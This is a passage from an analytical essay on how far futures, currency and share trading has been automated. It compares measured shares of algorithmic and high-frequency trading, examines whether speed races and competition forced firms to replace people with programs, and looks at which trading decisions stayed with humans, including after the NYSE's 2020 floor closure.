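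Official statements don't always agree on the total. According to the proposed rule, programs were involved in "over 60 percent" of futures volume. On the day the CFTC approved the proposal, its chairman said in *Statement of Chairman Timothy Massad Regarding Proposed Rule on Automated Trading* (2015) that "more than 70 percent" of trading had become automated over the last few years. Haynes and Roberts's product groups add up to 65.4% for 2014–16, so Massad's figure was either premature or calculated on a different basis.

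In March 2019, the CFTC announced a study by a different office from Haynes and Roberts's, covering how traders placed orders in 30 futures contracts from 2013 to 2018 (CFTC 2019). Gizmodo reported from it that livestock was the only one of the eight markets examined with an automated share below 70%. Haynes and Roberts also put energy, metals and grains below 70%. The results may differ partly because the studies cover different contracts and partly because counting orders gives more weight to programs. Haynes and Roberts's figures are better for a long-run series because their unit is clear and they cover all of CME's futures volume.

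Their tables also allow a better test of random pairing than the EBS data, because they give both the share of sides and the pairings for 19 large contracts. In corn, programs had 52.5% of sides in 2016–18. Random pairing predicts that programs would be on both sides of 27.6% of volume, and the actual figure was 29.0%. In Japanese yen futures, the prediction was 78.5% and the actual figure was 80.0%. The prediction is within four percentage points for every contract except gold and silver, where programs traded with each other somewhat more than random pairing predicts. Converting between shares of sides and shares of volume is therefore accurate enough for most purposes, at least where everybody trades in the same order book.

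### European shares, measured several ways

Without an order tag like CME's, researchers have to decide who counts as a high-frequency trader. *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2014), a study for ESMA, shows how much the measured share depends on that decision. It covers every message and trade in 100 shares from nine countries during May 2013, about 456 million messages and 10.5 million trades on 12 venues.

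They first identified 20 of 394 trading groups as HFT firms, using company websites, newspaper articles and industry events, and sometimes advice from supervisors. They then counted all trading by those 20 groups, and only that trading, as HFT. On this measure HFT was 24% of value traded.

They also classified firms by their speed in each share. If the quickest tenth of a firm's changes and cancellations came within 100 milliseconds of placing the order, all of its trading in that share counted as HFT. This raised the figure to 43%. Investment banks account for most of the difference. No bank was on the list of HFT firms, but banks did 61% of all trading by value, and about a third of the banks' trading passed the speed test. When a bank passed in a share, its slower orders for clients in that share counted too, so 43% is probably too high.

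By number of orders, the estimates were much higher, at 58% for the listed firms and 76% for the speed test. HFT firms place, cancel and reprice many orders that never trade. The same month of data can therefore put HFT at a quarter of the market or three quarters, depending on whether the measure is value traded by HFT firms or orders from anyone who passed the speed test.

HFT's measured share also depends heavily on the speed cutoff. It was 37% of value traded with a cutoff of 50 milliseconds and 60% with a cutoff of 500 milliseconds. No particular number of milliseconds marks the start of high-frequency trading. A fixed cutoff is also unsuitable for a long series, because ordinary execution algorithms start to meet it as computers and networks get faster. Comparing each firm with the typical speed on its exchange avoids that problem, but shows only which firms are relatively fast.

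Bouveret and colleagues treat the list's 24% and the speed test's 43% as lower and upper bounds. That seems reasonable for the whole sample, but not for every exchange. In Milan the list gave 25% and the speed test 20%. In Madrid the speed test gave 32%, but the list gave zero because none of the listed firms was a direct member of the exchange.

The choice between the two methods can even determine whether HFT's share appears to rise or fall. A German law on HFT came into force in the middle of the sample month. On the main German exchange, the listed firms' share of value fell from 23% before the law to 19% after it, while the share measured by the speed test rose from 34% to 36%. A few weeks of data can't show whether the law had any effect.

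By 2018 EU law had its own definition of high-frequency trading (HFT). A firm had to use infrastructure designed to reduce delays, let the system handle individual orders without human intervention, and send messages at a high rate. The usual test for the rate is an average of at least two messages a second in one security, or four a second across a venue, counting only securities with a liquid market. ESMA (2021) collected quarterly figures from 52 venues in 24 countries for 2018 and 2019. HFT accounted for around 60% of equity trading in both years, and the proportions traded by other algorithms and by people changed little.

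European HFT may well have grown in the five years between the two estimates, but the figures of 43% and 60% can't show by how much. Bouveret and colleagues could get 60% for May 2013 by raising their time threshold from a tenth of a second to half a second. The two estimates also covered different sets of shares and venues.

ESMA's figures show that bond trading was almost entirely non-algorithmic until mid-2019, and that algorithms other than HFT then reached about 80% in the third quarter. Traders don't usually change their methods that quickly, so a change at a few large venues, or in how those venues classified trades, seems more likely than mass adoption. In ESMA's derivatives category, which includes futures, about 70% of trades were still non-algorithmic at the end of 2019, nearly the reverse of the US futures figure a year earlier. Differences in products may explain some of the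 gap, and so may CME's broader label, which includes orders that a system only routes.

ESMA also counted the firms that used algorithms. On the largest venues, typically between 42% and 60% of members had notified regulators that they traded this way, and on some regional exchanges fewer than 10% had. These shares are a poor guide to volume, because one large firm can trade more than dozens of small ones, but they show that many members had reported no algorithmic trading.

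### The American estimates of 50% to 73%

The most-quoted figures for HFT in US shares date from 2009 and 2010. In a January 2010 consultation on how the share market worked, the SEC summarised press reports that typically put HFT at 50% of volume or higher, and warned that the term did not yet have a clear definition. The consultancy TABB Group estimated the share at 73% in 2009 and attributed that volume to about 2% of trading firms. It later put the share at 61% for 2009 and about half for 2012.

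These estimates are closer to informed guesses than to the CFTC's futures data, because none of them came from a tag on each order. Even so, HFT's share plausibly fell after 2009, since high-frequency firms trade more when prices move a lot and US share prices were much calmer in 2012 than in early 2009. Pension funds still had large orders to execute in calm markets, and their brokers' algorithms kept splitting them.

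HFT's share can therefore fall without people's share rising. In an invented example, HFT accounts for 60 of every 100 sides of trades, execution algorithms for 25 and people for 15. HFT firms then cut their trading by a third, to 40 sides, while execution algorithms take three sides from people. Of the 80 sides left, HFT has 40, execution algorithms 28 and people 12. HFT's share has dropped from 60% to 50%, but the automated share is still 85%. Execution algorithms are in fact a large part of share trading, and market participants told Chaboud and colleagues that these algorithms were relatively more common there than in currency trading.

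A falling HFT share is therefore poor evidence that automation has reached a limit. The table lists HFT separately from automated trading as a whole.

| Market | Period | Share | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro-dollar and dollar-yen on EBS | End of 2007 | Near 60% | Volume with a program on at least one side | Chaboud and colleagues |
| Euro-yen on EBS | End of 2007 | About 80% | Volume with a program on at least one side | Chaboud and colleagues |
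| All currencies on EBS | 2018 report | About 70% | Orders from algorithms | BIS |
| US currency futures | 2012–14; 2014–16; 2016–18 | Almost 80%; 82.7%; 84.4% | Automated sides of volume* | CFTC; Haynes and Roberts |
| US interest-rate futures | Same | 67%; 66.8%; 71.2% | Same* | Same |
| US share-index futures | Same | 62%; 71.6%; 73.7% | Same* | Same |
| US energy futures | Same | About 47%; 57.5%; 66.5% | Same* | Same |
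| US metals futures | Same | About 47%; 54.1%; 67.6% | Same* | Same |
| US farm futures | Same | At least 38%; 48.5%; 55.5% | Same* | Same |
| EU shares | May 2013 | 24% | Value traded by listed HFT firms | Bouveret and colleagues |
| EU shares | May 2013 | 43% | Value traded by firms passing a speed test for HFT | Bouveret and colleagues |
| EU shares | 2018–19 | About 60% | Volume meeting the EU's legal definition of HFT | ESMA |
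| EU bonds | Third quarter of 2019 | About 80% | Algorithmic trading other than HFT | ESMA |
| EU derivatives | Fourth quarter of 2019 | About 30% | Algorithmic trades, including HFT | ESMA |
| US shares | 2009 | 61% or 73% | Estimated HFT volume | TABB Group |

*The CFTC's wording for 2012–14 is "on at least one side", but the figures probably count sides.

### Had the share stopped rising?

Among the US futures groups, currencies came closest to levelling off. Their automated share rose by about three points between the first two periods and by less than two between the second and third. The share traded by people at screens still fell from 16.3% to 14.4%, a pace at which it would halve in about eleven years. These figures fit either a ceiling on the automated share a little above 84% or a slow rise past 90%.

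In interest-rate futures, a pause in the growth of automated trading could easily have been mistaken for a ceiling. The automated share was 67% in 2012–14 and 66.8% in 2014–16, but then rose to 71.2%.

Two-year averages can also hide a fall. Programs' average share of volume in CME's main S&P 500 future, the E-mini, rose from 70.3% to 72.9% between the last two periods, and in crude oil from 60.4% to 69.4%. But Haynes and Roberts's daily data show that the share of trades between two programs fell in both contracts during 2016–18. Haynes and Roberts left the reason for future study. Programs' daily share in several contracts also moves in a regular cycle as the contracts near expiry, when traders move their positions into the next contract, often by hand. A single week's figure could therefore be misleading.

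The Nasdaq 100 future was the only large contract in which programs' average share fell, from 77.1% to 74.0%. Most of the drop happened in the first half of 2017. Total volume grew from 134 million contracts to 176 million, so automated volume still rose, from about 103 million to 130 million. The share fell because manual volume rose faster, from about 30 million to 45 million.

In the S&P 500 future, by contrast, total volume fell from 891 million contracts to 795 million. Automated volume fell by about 7% and manual volume by about 20%, so the automated share rose even though programs traded less. Measuring a handover to machines therefore requires volumes as well as shares, because the automated share can rise when manual traders leave and fall when more of them arrive, even if no trader changes methods.

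A ceiling might come from small traders, who automated much less of their trading than large ones did. Haynes and Roberts count an account as large on any day when it does at least 0.5% of a contract's volume. In the S&P 500 future in 2016–18, only 424 accounts ever qualified, but they did more than half of the trading, and about 93% of their volume was automated. More than 115,000 accounts traded in smaller amounts, and only about 47% of their volume was automated. If the large traders had automated the rest of their trading, the programs' share of all volume would have risen only from about 73% to 77%. For it to go much higher, small traders would have had to automate more or leave.

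In corn, by contrast, large accounts still did more than a third of their volume by hand, so full automation by large traders alone would have raised the programs' share from about 52% to 71%. Much of the slower adoption in corn was therefore among the traders who could most easily afford the technology, and the programs' share could probably have risen above its 2018 level.

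## Did competition force traders to automate?

A firm might replace its traders with programs because it is losing money to rivals that use them, or because a program costs less than a trader. Either reason could explain the rising share of automated trading in US futures and on EBS. Only the first fits the competitive delegation thesis, in which competition forces firms to automate even if they would rather keep people in charge. The evidence for this pressure is fairly strong in market making but much weaker for the programs that carry out investors' orders.

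### How a speed race works

In latency arbitrage, fast traders accept a market maker's outdated offers before the market maker can update them. Suppose the market maker earns one cent a share on ordinary trades, half of a two-cent spread, and loses four cents a share on outdated offers. If fast traders take 10 of every 100 shares this way, the market maker earns 90 cents on the other 90 shares and loses 40 cents, for a net gain of 50 cents. If they take 25 of every 100, the market maker earns 75 cents and loses a dollar, for a net loss of 25 cents.

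The market maker can then widen the spread, stop trading, or buy equipment fast enough to withdraw old offers in time. The equipment helps only until rivals buy something faster. Suppose two equally fast firms compete for $10 million a year of these profits and win half each. Faster equipment costs $4 million a year. A firm that buys it alone wins every race and keeps $6 million after the expense, up from $5 million. If both buy it, they split the races again and keep $1 million each.

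| | Rival stays slow | Rival buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays slow | Firm earns $5 million | Firm earns nothing |
| Firm buys speed | Firm earns $6 million | Firm earns $1 million |

A firm is $1 million better off buying speed, whether or not its rival does. So both firms buy it and earn $1 million each, though they would have earned $5 million each if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome depends on the price of speed, since neither firm would buy it at $6 million a year.

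Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) traced the prize in this race to the rule that exchanges process messages one at a time. Under that rule, one firm's message comes first even if every firm sees the news at the same moment and owns the same equipment. The rule dates from human trading, when nobody could exploit a lead of a millionth of a second. The paper proposed that exchanges match orders in short batches instead, which would make such a lead worth very little. The race therefore needs a particular market rule as well as competing firms, which qualifies the claim that competition alone is enough.

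### Races between Chicago and New York, and in London

The future on the S&P 500 share index trades in Chicago, and a fund that tracks the same index trades in New York. Their prices should move together, so when one moves first, a trader can profit from the gap by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. Budish, Cramton and Shim valued this trade at about $75 million a year. They found that as traders spent money on speed, the median duration of a gap fell from 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit per contract hardly changed.

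A person needs about 200 milliseconds to react to a signal, so in 2005 people were already too slow to exploit the typical gap, and later increases in speed determined which programs won.

The $75 million covers a single pair of products. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, measured races across a whole exchange. The London Stock Exchange, at the request of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, supplied every message to and from its system for 43 trading days in 2015. These roughly 2.2 billion messages included the failed attempts that ordinary order-book data leave out, which are needed to identify who lost a race. Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel offers in the same share, on the same side and at the same price, within half a millisecond at most. At least one had to succeed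 and one to fail.

They found 537 races a day, or about one a minute, in the average share of the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies. If messages had arrived at random, two would have fallen as close together as they do in a race fewer than four times a day, so almost none of the races were coincidences. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's system. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the day in the average share but accounted for 22% of trading by value.

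The average race was worth only about £2. Race profits totalled about 53 pence for every £10,000 traded outside races, while investors paid a little over £3 per £10,000 in effective spread, the cost of trading immediately. From these figures, Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would cut that cost by 17%. They estimate that races are worth around £60 million a year in British shares and, by extrapolation, $5 billion a year in shares worldwide.

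These results measure the pressure on firms that already had programs. A person making markets by hand would have faced more pressure. The share of trading in races rose to 44% when Aquilina and colleagues widened their definition to include races of up to 3 milliseconds. A person's reaction time is more than sixty times that long, so a human market maker would have left old prices exposed in practically every race.

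Slower firms had not disappeared from London, though. Participants outside the six most successful racers supplied 58% of the offers that traders hit in races. Aquilina and colleagues show how a slow firm can stay in business. Suppose *N* fast firms compete, a market maker loses *L* when a rival hits an old offer, and the market maker earns *S* from ordinary trades between one piece of news and the next. A slow market maker loses every race, so it breaks even when *S* = *L*. A fast market maker withdraws its offer in time in one race out of *N*, so it earns

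*S* − *L*(*N* − 1)/*N*, which is *L*/*N* when *S* = *L*.

A fast firm can also expect to earn *L*/*N* by racing to hit other firms' offers, so it has no reason to undercut the slow firm's spread. The slow firm therefore recovers its losses from investors.

This counts against the idea that slow firms must speed up or leave. It is weaker evidence that human traders could survive, because the slow firm in the model only breaks even, with nothing left over for salaries. Most slow participants in London were also probably running programs, just slower ones than the best. Some may have been investors whose orders happened to be in the order book when news arrived.

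### When one firm's speed pushes others to follow

In the two-firm example, the gain from buying speed is the same whether or not the rival buys it, but adoption can spread by contagion only if each purchase makes the next one more attractive. *Equilibrium Fast Trading* (Biais, Foucault and Moinas, 2015) studies when institutions buy speed and whether they buy too much. In the model, fast connections help traders find good prices among many venues, but also let them see news early. Everyone else then risks trading with someone better informed, and prices get worse to allow for that risk.

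Their early draft, *Equilibrium High Frequency Trading* (2011), gives formulas that make it possible to follow this with numbers. Each institution has its own reason to trade, such as tax or a wish to reduce risk, which is worth δ to it. News moves the value of the asset up or down by ε. A slow institution finds someone to trade with only with probability ρ, while a fast one always does and also knows the news. Take δ = 8, ε = 10 and ρ = 0.8:

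- If nobody is fast, each institution expects to gain ρδ = 6.4.
- The first institution to become fast expects ε = 10.
- If everybody is fast, each expects δ/2 = 4, before paying for the equipment.
- An institution that stays slow when nearly all the others are fast gets nothing, because prices are now so poor that it stops trading.

The advantage of being fast is thus 3.6 for the first institution to buy. It dips to 3.2 as others join, then climbs to 5 as the fast proportion rises from 29% to 86%, because each new fast rival hurts slow institutions more than fast ones. If all institutions are the same size and speed costs 3.4, adoption can stop at about 8%, where the advantage no longer exceeds the cost. It can also reach 100% if institutions expect one another to buy, which leaves each with 0.6, compared with 6.4 when none were fast.

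A 2013 version of the paper describes waves of investment in which institutions buy speed "just to keep up with the others". This is close to a mathematical form of the competitive delegation thesis. It also makes a ceiling on adoption hard to forecast, because adoption of the same technology at the same price can settle at either 8% or 100%, depending on what people expect. In slides on the model, Biais and colleagues limit this contagion to markets where slow traders can find a partner at least half the time and many institutions are already fast. In other markets, each new fast trader can make speed less attractive to the next.

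In the model, equipment costs every institution the same, but large ones can use it in more markets, so institutions below a certain size stay slow. This fits the market for S&P 500 futures, where large accounts had automated far more of their trading than small ones. But any technology with a high fixed cost would produce the same pattern, even if nobody bought it out of fear.

Biais and colleagues conclude that institutions buy too much speed, because each ignores the harm it does to the rest. The best amount is usually above zero, since speed also helps traders find one another. The size of the harm is disputed. *Do high frequency traders need to be regulated?* cites a contrary argument by Jovanovic and Menkveld that fast market makers can change their prices quickly, so they face less risk from news and are more willing to trade. In their 2011 draft, Biais and colleagues also concede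 that one study of the NYSE seems to contradict their model. Trades moved prices less after a change that made algorithmic trading easier there, but the model predicts that they would move prices more. Biais and colleagues reply that the change may also have helped slow traders find trading partners.

### Programs against people in the laboratory

Programs had advantages besides speed. *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (2001), by Das, Hanson and colleagues at IBM, describes an experiment in which people and programs traded in the same market. In a continuous double auction, as in an order book, anyone can announce or accept a price at any time. In experiments of this type, each trader receives a private price limit. A buyer told to pay no more than $110 who buys at $100 makes $10. The limits stand in for clients' instructions, so the experiment tests how well a trader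 carries out an order, not how well a trader chooses what to own.

The programs consistently made significantly more than the people. This surprised the IBM team, because all-human markets and all-program markets had both come close to the largest total gain that theory allows. The programs therefore had little room to do better by enlarging the total. Much of their lead probably came out of the people's share, and that sort of loss would push a person to get a program too.

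Later experiments mostly gave the same result. *Human-Agent Auction Interactions* (De Luca and Cliff, 2011) found that a newer program, Adaptive-Aggressive, also beat people. *Why Robots Failed* found that people sometimes outperformed programs that dealt with one order at a time, but never programs that handled several at once. Much of the programs' advantage may therefore have come from handling many orders at once, which takes no special insight into the market.

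Later simulations cast doubt on how sophisticated such programs needed to be. Adaptive-Aggressive, which its developers had tested in fewer than 30,000 simulated sessions, was considered the best published strategy for about a decade. *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (Snashall and Cliff, 2019) reported more than a million sessions, in which an IBM program from 2002 routinely beat it. The winner also depended on which other programs were in the market and in what proportions.

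In *Methods Matter*, Cliff and Rollins (2020) then tested a program with no intelligence, designed to trade at zero profit. In their more realistic simulator, it consistently made more money than two of the well-known adaptive programs. The rules of an order book help explain this result. A program that may pay up to $110 bids $110, but if somebody is already offering to sell at $100, the trade happens at $100 and the program makes $10. It also rarely misses a trade by holding out for a better price.

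These simulated markets contained no people, so they don't show that the zero-profit program would have beaten IBM's human subjects. But they make it plausible that a trading firm could have earned a good return from fairly simple software. That would have made automation easier to afford, whatever the firm's reason for wanting it.

### Lower costs, new rules and investors' demand

The simplest rival explanation is that programs cost less than human traders. Cliff and Rollins write that firms cut their human staff because programs outperformed them and needed no pay, holidays or sleep. They also suggest that academic papers on trading programs may have started the process. Cliff designed one of the programs that IBM tested, so he may be overstating his own field's influence. Large savings are more plausible, since a single program at a large investment bank may handle $20 billion or more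 of orders a day, according to Snashall and Cliff. If a program does the work of ten traders, the bank saves ten salaries whether or not other banks use such programs.

Saving on traders' wages explains automation at high-frequency firms less well. Biais and colleagues quote a 2007 newspaper article reporting that Goldman Sachs was spending tens of millions of dollars on trading technology and had more people working on it than on the trading desk. Aquilina and colleagues report that firms racing to trade faster paid for things such as microwave links between cities, undersea cables and space on the roofs of exchanges, which would not have reduced their wage bills.

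New rules also favoured programs. Regulation NMS in America and the first version of MiFID in Europe encouraged new venues to compete with the old exchanges, and trading in each share spread across them. Biais and colleagues report that by May 2011 the London Stock Exchange had only 51% of trading in FTSE 100 shares, with 27.5% on Chi-X and most of the rest on two other new venues. American shares now trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues. Unlike a person, a program can compare prices on all of them at once. The earlier change to decimal prices had favoured programs in a similar way.

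Futures are a good test of this explanation because trading in a futures contract usually stays on one exchange. Programs came to do most of the trading on CME's exchanges even though traders had no scattered market to search. So fragmentation can't have been necessary for automation, though it probably sped it up in shares. On EBS, too, the platform's own decision to admit programs triggered automation. Rules like these determined when traders could automate, or when it became worthwhile, but they don't explain why so many did.

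Some investors wanted automation, including the hedge funds that traded on EBS through programs. Pension funds had an obvious use for execution algorithms, which could split their large orders. Other customers were less keen, including American farmers and ranchers and, at least at first, LIFFE's customers for interest-rate futures. Investor demand is also hard to separate from cost, because pension funds mostly want cheaper trades from their brokers.

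### Who could have carried on by hand?

Competition forces a firm to automate when its rivals' automation makes its own trading results worse. This happens in a speed race, even if the firm's traders are as good as ever and its customers stay loyal. If automation only saves money, a firm that changes nothing trades as well as it did before.

Execution algorithms put pressure on manual brokers mostly through cost. Suppose a broker sells a pension fund's 200,000 shares by hand. If a rival broker uses a program to sell another client's shares, the first sale doesn't become any harder. The pension fund may still move its business to the cheaper broker, but any firm with high prices faces that pressure, and the client benefits from it. A broker could also keep some people for large or awkward orders if clients were willing to pay for them. Cost is not the only pressure, though, because fast traders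 make badly timed orders more expensive, and a fund may want an execution algorithm partly as protection against them.

Market makers had less choice, because faster rivals could take money from them. Aquilina and colleagues found that market makers lost money on average when traders hit their offers in races, and made a modest profit on other trades. This was true of fast and slow firms alike, but the fastest could cancel their offers in time more often. The top six racers made about 80% of the successful cancellations in races. A market maker who stayed slow had to charge a wider spread or accept the losses.

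Comparing busy and quiet markets also helps separate the explanations. Automation should save the most labour where there are many orders to handle, so a firm has less reason to automate in a quiet market. Losses to faster rivals depend more on the share of trading that happens in races. In the FTSE 250, which covers the next 250 British companies by size after the FTSE 100, each share had 70 races a day, about an eighth as many as in the FTSE 100. But races accounted for 17% of its trading by value, compared with 22% for the larger companies. In British shares, at least, a slow market maker wasn't much safer in a quiet market. If human traders remained longer in quieter markets generally, as they did in dairy futures, the cost of automating is a likelier reason than the absence of faster rivals. Dairy futures may also have had fewer races, since fewer closely related prices move ahead of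 them.

This evidence is stronger on why firms with programs bought faster ones than on why firms first replaced people with programs. The London data come from 2015, and even the 2005 gaps between Chicago and New York were too short for a human trader to exploit. Biais and colleagues suggested tracking the number of trading desks on EBS equipped for algorithms, to see whether it grew faster as it rose. That would fit contagion, but falling equipment prices could also cause it. Records of individual market makers from the years when many still worked by hand would be more useful. If their losses to faster traders rose before they automated, competition probably forced them to. If they automated while manual trading was still paying well, they were more likely trying to save money.

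## Which decisions stayed with people?

From late 2016 to late 2018, programs accounted for 77% of outright trading in the E-mini, CME's main S&P 500 future, but only 32% of spread trading. An outright trade involves one contract with one expiry date, while a spread trade combines two or more contracts in a single order. Haynes and Roberts measured both on the same exchange with the same order label, so the gap must come from the trades or the people making them.

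Most E-mini spreads probably come from investors who want to keep a position after a contract expires. A fund that holds the September contract can sell it and buy the December one. The price could move between the two trades, so the fund sends one order for both at an agreed price difference, say 5 points. If news moves the index by 10 points, both contracts move by nearly the same amount, so the difference hardly changes. The news leaves a market maker's outright offer on the September contract badly outdated but hardly affects an offer on the spread. Faster rivals are therefore much less of a threat in the spread market, and trading there is slower. By volume, about 87% of the standing spread orders that traded had waited more than a minute, compared with about 17% of outright orders.

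Floor traders had another explanation for why people still handled spreads. Gousgounis and Onur (2016) report that when CME announced the closure of its futures pits, Treasury traders objected that Globex couldn't readily handle calendar spreads "with tails", in which the two sides differ in size. Soybean brokers said the same of trades in unusual ratios of soybeans to the meal and oil made from them. They were defending their jobs, but the gaps they described in the software were specific. But complexity doesn't explain the E-mini figure, because swapping one September contract for one December contract is about as simple as a spread can be.

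Evidence from other futures suggests that the amount of spread trading mattered more. The figures below are calculated from Haynes and Roberts's data for 2016–18 and exclude trades that paired a spread with an outright.

| Future | Outright volume automated | Spread volume automated | Spreads as a share of all volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (E-mini) | 77% | 32% | 8% |
| Gold | 78% | 23% | 12% |
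| Ten-year US Treasury note | 79% | 52% | 14% |
| Corn | 65% | 46% | 44% |
| Crude oil | 76% | 66% | 46% |
| Eurodollar (US short-term interest rates) | 70% | 74% | 48% |

Programs did much of the spread trading in markets where spreads made up nearly half of all trading, and in Eurodollar futures they handled a larger share of spread trading than of outright trading. Traders had less reason to pay for a program where spreads were a small business, much of it concentrated in the weeks before expiry. The automated share of E-mini spread trading was also rising quickly, up from 23% in the previous two years. Spreads accounted for only about a fifth of the E-mini's manual volume, so most of what people still traded by hand was outrights.

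The Nasdaq 100 future was the one large contract in which the automated share fell. Spreads don't explain the fall, because spread trading shrank and programs' share of outright trading fell from 80% to 76%. About three quarters of the extra manual volume came from small accounts, though there were no more of them than before. Some large accounts also seem to have been trading rapidly by hand. Manual buying and selling that cancelled out within a minute rose from 1.9% to 4.8% of large accounts' volume. Haynes and Roberts give no reason for the change, but it shows that a market can become more manual even in the kind of trading where programs are usually strongest.

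### What people do in an automated firm

At a high-frequency trading firm, people do most of their work before a trade happens. Researchers look for a pattern that might make money and test it on past prices. Programmers turn it into software, and managers decide how much money to risk on it and set limits on order size, total position and losses. Software checks each order against these limits before it leaves the firm. During the day, people watch the programs for odd behaviour, change settings and switch a program off if necessary.

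People can't review individual trading decisions in time, because programs finish a speed race long before a person can react. In 2013 the CFTC's *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* noted that traditional safeguards had relied on human judgment and human speeds.

Limits set in advance can still give people a good deal of control. Suppose a faulty program buys $1 million of shares a second. A trader who needs 15 seconds to notice, decide and press the off switch stops it after it has bought $15 million. A $2 million position limit stops it after two seconds, even if nobody is watching. Whoever sets the limit therefore has more control over the loss than the trader watching the screen, provided that the limit is sensible and the software enforces it.

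An advisory committee to the CFTC also wanted people to intervene during trading. It recommended that some high-speed systems require human approval or supervision once trading passes a set amount of money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Derivatives Markets* (2025). Approval could work for adding to a large position, which can often wait. A market maker's program can't wait for approval to withdraw an outdated offer, so a firm would have to allow automatic cancellations. People may also notice a fault without knowing what is causing it, as in some of the worst trading failures.

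Official evidence suggests that some firms don't manage their controls well. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined a sample of firms that trade with their own money for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The weaknesses it found included unclear responsibility for trade controls, inconsistent records of testing, too few resources for surveillance, and compliance staff whose technical knowledge varied, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*. The FCA required two firms to attest formally to their progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

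Unclear responsibility is particularly worrying, because a limit that nobody is in charge of may stay in place long after the program or the market has changed. These findings would fit Hendrycks's prediction that oversight fades over time, but a single review can't show whether oversight had been getting worse.

### The floor closure of March 2020

The NYSE closed its trading floor on 23 March 2020 because of COVID-19, while electronic trading continued. This gave economists a rare chance to see what happened to prices when floor traders suddenly left. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compared shares listed on the NYSE with similar shares listed on Nasdaq, which had no trading floor.

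The pandemic was disrupting every market at the time, so comparing NYSE trading before and after the closure would not have isolated the closure's effect. Brogaard and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in NYSE shares with the change in similar Nasdaq shares. For example, if the bid–ask spread rose from 10 cents to 17 on the NYSE shares and from 10 to 15 on the Nasdaq ones, the method would attribute 5 cents of the NYSE rise to the general turmoil and the other 2 to the closure. It assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved together, which is a strong assumption for spring 2020 because the pandemic hit some industries much harder than others. Matching similar shares only partly solves this problem.

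Brogaard and colleagues found that closing the floor led to wider spreads and larger pricing errors, which are roughly temporary departures of a share's price from its underlying value. The errors grew by 2–6%, according to the University at Buffalo (2023), where co-author Roesch works. An early version of the paper, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, also found higher volatility. The effects were strongest around the opening and closing auctions, when trading is most complex. Brogaard and colleagues argued that some of a market maker's work is hard to automate because it isn't routine.

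The floor then reopened in stages, which helped Brogaard and colleagues investigate the cause. Floor brokers, who handle orders for clients, returned in May, and designated market makers, the specialists' successors, returned in mid-June. They conclude that people meeting in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. As a second reason, Roesch told the university that clients can give a broker some discretion over how to carry out an order.

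This is good evidence that the floor still did something useful, but it isn't a direct comparison of people with machines, because brokers and investors could still make decisions away from the floor and trade electronically. The closure mainly removed face-to-face contact and the special order types available through the floor. An NYSE study published in May 2020 credited floor traders with tighter spreads and lower volatility. Nasdaq's chief economist disputed the claim that human market makers calm markets under stress (Mackintosh, 2020, *Are Designated Market Makers Really Better in Stressed Markets*), but both exchanges had a commercial interest in the answer.

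The NYSE lost little business at first from the closure. A Reuters story that month, published by the Lincoln Daily News as *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*, reported no significant drop in its market share. The floor may have improved prices, but too little for its closure to drive many customers away within two months. The competitive delegation thesis mostly concerns human involvement that slows a firm down. Here people apparently improved the product, and competition still gave the exchange little immediate reason to keep them.

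### Closing auctions and large options orders

The NYSE sets each stock's official closing price in an auction at 4 p.m. Orders accumulate beforehand and then trade together at one price. Many funds value their holdings at that price, and by 2020 closing auctions made up more than 10% of US share trading. Floor brokers still entered 35% of the orders in the NYSE's auction by hand.

Part of the reason was a rule that favoured floor brokers. Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, explain that most traders had to submit their orders by 3:50 p.m., but floor brokers could enter or change theirs until ten seconds before the close. The exchange published forecasts of the closing price and volume but left the brokers' orders out until 3:55. Just before 3:55, the forecast covered only 58% of the volume that eventually traded, compared with 98% on Nasdaq, where everyone had the same access.

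When the floor closed, the brokers' late orders stopped and the forecasts became more accurate. The share of final volume already matched at 3:55 rose from 56% to 84%, and the gap between the forecast price and the final one shrank by about 31%. Both changes reversed after the floor reopened on 26 May, which makes it hard to attribute the improvement to the pandemic.

Hu and Murphy's findings about the close are compatible with those of Brogaard and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Forecasts before the auction can be accurate even if the trading around it has wider spreads and more volatility. Hu and Murphy also suggest that the two results are connected. Some firms that act as designated market makers also employ floor brokers, so the late-order privilege may partly pay them for keeping spreads narrow during the day.

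The privilege also explains why brokers could keep this work without being better at it than a program. Kolchin reports in *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened* that only a quarter of them were back on the day the floor reopened, but their late orders already made up 19.1% of the closing auction, compared with an average of 32.9% before the closure. Clients evidently wanted the later deadline, and a few brokers were enough to provide it. The NYSE had good reason to keep the arrangement. Hu and Murphy estimate that the fees on these orders brought it an extra $52–101 million in 2018.

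People had a clearer role in difficult auctions. The NYSE's *Q1 2021 Options Review* (2021) says designated market makers on the floor can run auctions by hand and apply judgment to especially complex cases. If a company has just announced a takeover, for example, its last price may be of little use, and a market maker can talk to brokers about what their clients would pay.

Large options trades pose a similar problem. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell something at a set price by a set date, so a single stock can have hundreds of options with different prices and dates. Many rarely trade, so an investor who wants large amounts of several at once may find few standing offers on the screen, and entering the orders one at a time would reveal the plan. On a trading floor, a broker can describe the whole package to a group of market makers and ask for one price.

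Evidence on how well options floors do this is weaker than the evidence on shares, because much of it comes from the exchanges that run the floors. Cboe's chief executive told Reuters in 2020 that customers would decide when its floor would close. But exchanges influence that decision through their fees. Markets Media reports that the NYSE has cut the cost of permits for its options floor and offers discounts on open-outcry trades. Floor trading therefore reflects some mix of customers' preference for human negotiation and the exchange's pricing.

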